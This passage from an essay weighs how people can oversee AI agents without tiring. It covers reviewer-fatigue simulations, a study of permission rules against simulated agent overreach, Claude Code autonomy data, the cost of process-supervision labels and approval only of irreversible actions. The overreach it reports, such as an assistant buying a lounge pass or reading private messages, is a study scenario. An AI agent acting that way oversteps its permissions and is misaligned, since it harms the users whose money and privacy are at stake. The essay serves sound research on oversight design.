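Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what this does to a policy of asking about everything. A language model scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, with simple rules handling the clear cases, and the system sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. After $\ell$ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

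$$\rho(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell-K)\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $K=25$, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and catches only one dangerous action in five by the 65th. If the system sends every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends only the riskiest 64%, the figure is 42%, even though some dangerous actions now run without any review. With $K=50$, the best policy sends 72% of actions and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when it sends them all.

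Turan weights the worst kind of missed action 50 times as heavily as a needless request. With a reviewer who never tired, that weighting would justify asking about almost everything. Turan says the opposite result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The formula still needs testing on real people. It also covers only single actions, and nobody has shown that people tire at the same rate when they read a few plans a day.

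### Rules written beforehand

A user could avoid most of these requests by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

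One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had already allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Software then applied the rules.

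| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The standing rules protected people least. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving everything was statistically significant, but the difference from automated review was not. Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups.

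The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group this way. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked every overreaching action and no required ones, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

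The study also provides numbers for the cost formula. People in the rules group spent about 98 seconds each answering requests, which leaves only about 31 seconds for writing four rules. If the rules stayed in force, every later day would take 98 seconds instead of 142, and writing the rules would have saved time even on the first day. These are averages from small groups, and the difference in total time could be due to chance. The rules group also let through about 1.4 more overreaching actions per person, and the harm from those could easily outweigh the 44 seconds saved.

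The experiment should be read with some caution because it had no real consequences and Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without these participants, but that left only 16 people in the group.

Permissions only partly resemble plans. A standing rule is like a workflow because someone writes it once and software enforces it on every run. Approving each action is like approving each plan because the effort recurs. But a permission, like the classifier's verdict on a command, doesn't show whether the action will help finish the task, and users seem to push back on plans far more than on permission requests. There is also no reason to expect four rules, written in half a minute by someone guessing at future cases, to work as well as a procedure that engineers had tested for a week. The study is better evidence about effort, and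 about people's reluctance to commit in advance, than about the quality of workflows.

Programmers who use coding agents show a different problem from Yan's participants, whose rules left most decisions open. By June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing certain commands, and Anthropic reports that many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command.

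### Watching instead of approving

The formula also assumes that people approve plans at the same rate however long they have used a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found otherwise for single actions in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping, and half of them lasted under about 45 seconds.)

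Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. At Anthropic, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so users may have been stepping in where they were needed.

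But the interruptions are weak evidence of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had what they needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns alone. The data can't show whether they were watching those turns. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have differed from other users at the start.

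A user who watches the agent spends time that neither $r$ nor $t$ includes. Unlike an approver, she also has to notice a problem before the agent finishes acting on it. The agent reduces this burden somewhat by stopping to ask questions, but it won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

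### From 800,000 labels to a few hundred

The best historical measure of $T$ comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI compared process and outcome supervision on mathematics problems. People marked each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing 1,085,590 labels. About 800,000 of these, covering 75,000 solutions, remained after the team removed quality checks and unfinished tasks, which is why the dataset is called PRM800K.

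The paper doesn't report hours or costs. If each label took 15 seconds, an illustrative figure, the labeling would have taken about 4,500 hours, or more than two years for one person working full-time. An overseer could read 90,000 plans in that time, at three minutes per plan. Outcome labels for the same problems needed no human labelers, because a program could check the final answers.

Lightman and colleagues tried to limit the labelling effort. They admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Early on, labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, so the team later had them stop at the first mistake. The team also showed them mainly wrong solutions that the current step-judging model had rated highly, because labels on those would improve the model most. In a smaller experiment where a model stood in for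 the labellers, one label on a solution selected in this way was worth about 2.6 labels on solutions chosen at random.

Developers can now avoid such labelling. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists many methods that produce the labels automatically. In Math-Shepherd, one of the best known, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program labels the step according to how often the final answer is right. These labels take little human effort, but they are noisy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that they depend heavily on which model writes the completions, and that a bad step can get a good label if the model tends to correct itself later. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, reports that automatic labels can still be worse than those from people or model judges.

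Each of these labels predicts the final result, whereas the human labellers judged whether a step was correct and reasonable in itself. Developers who reward steps with these labels therefore give up local reward, even though they appear to be supervising the process.

A model can also judge the steps directly, which leaves people to check a sample. *PRO-Step* (2026), a method for training search agents, used one model to label the steps. People who checked 50 runs by hand agreed with 84% of the labels. Agreement was high for answers and moderate for searches, but barely better than chance for intermediate reasoning. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) had people check 450 labels, and they corrected 46.

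*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a step-judging model without human labels or known answers. The researchers used a language model to estimate where the first mistake in each PRM800K solution most likely was, judging many solutions together. The resulting step-judging model was about as good at picking out correct solutions as ones trained on human labels. Training took 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for the ordinary method. *ScalePRM* (2025) also uses no human labels or known answers.

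So $T$ can now be close to zero in human time, at least in mathematics. But if people never label the steps, the judging model may miss errors it shares with the model it judges, and only an independent audit would reveal them.

### Turning an approved plan into a workflow

An overseer who has approved a plan may not need to approve it again for a similar task. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a system that extracts a template from the log of a completed run and adapts it to later tasks. Across five sets of tasks, the system halved the cost of running the agent and cut delays by 27%, while keeping 96.6% of the best performance. In *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025), reuse cut delays by 93%, but mainly because 93% of the test requests could reuse an earlier plan.

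Neither system involves a person approving plans, so these savings are in computing. Reusing approved plans would also save an overseer's time if checking that an old plan fits takes less time than reading a new one. Suppose 80% of runs reuse an approved plan and each takes half a minute to check, while new plans still take three minutes. The average review time would fall from three minutes per run to one. The overseer could also read a plan much more carefully if she knew it would be reused, since an hour's review of a plan that serves 200 runs adds only 18 seconds per run.

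A system that reuses an approved plan may apply it to cases the approval wasn't meant to cover. The reader who asked about iron supplements restricted her plan to people with normal iron levels. If a system reused that plan for someone with anaemia, it would leave out the relevant trials, even though every step had been approved. Before reusing a plan, engineers therefore have to separate the general steps from the personal ones, state which tasks the plan suits, and test it on past cases with known answers. This is much of the work of writing a workflow, but they start with a draft that has already worked at least once.

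Yan suggests a similar approach for permissions. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule for that person and keep asking about everyone else. The user would then confirm a rule based on her own decisions, which may be easier than guessing at a rule for cases she hasn't seen.

### Asking only about what cannot be undone

An overseer can also review only the actions where a mistake would be permanent, which seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions taken through its API, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would produce one or two approval requests on average. Even at a minute each, these would take less time than reading the plan, and there would probably be far too few to tire her.

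For everything else, the agent could act and leave the user to correct mistakes afterwards. Yan proposes a short countdown before a reversible action, during which the user can cancel it. She doesn't have to do anything if she is content to let the action run, but the countdown protects her only if she is looking.

Someone still has to decide which actions are irreversible. Claude made that judgement for Anthropic's figure, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Some harms are also permanent without looking it. An agent that reads a private message, for example, can't undo that the way it can restore a file from a backup. A research agent might take no irreversible action at all and still wrongly tell a reader that iron is safe for her, which could harm her if she acts on it.
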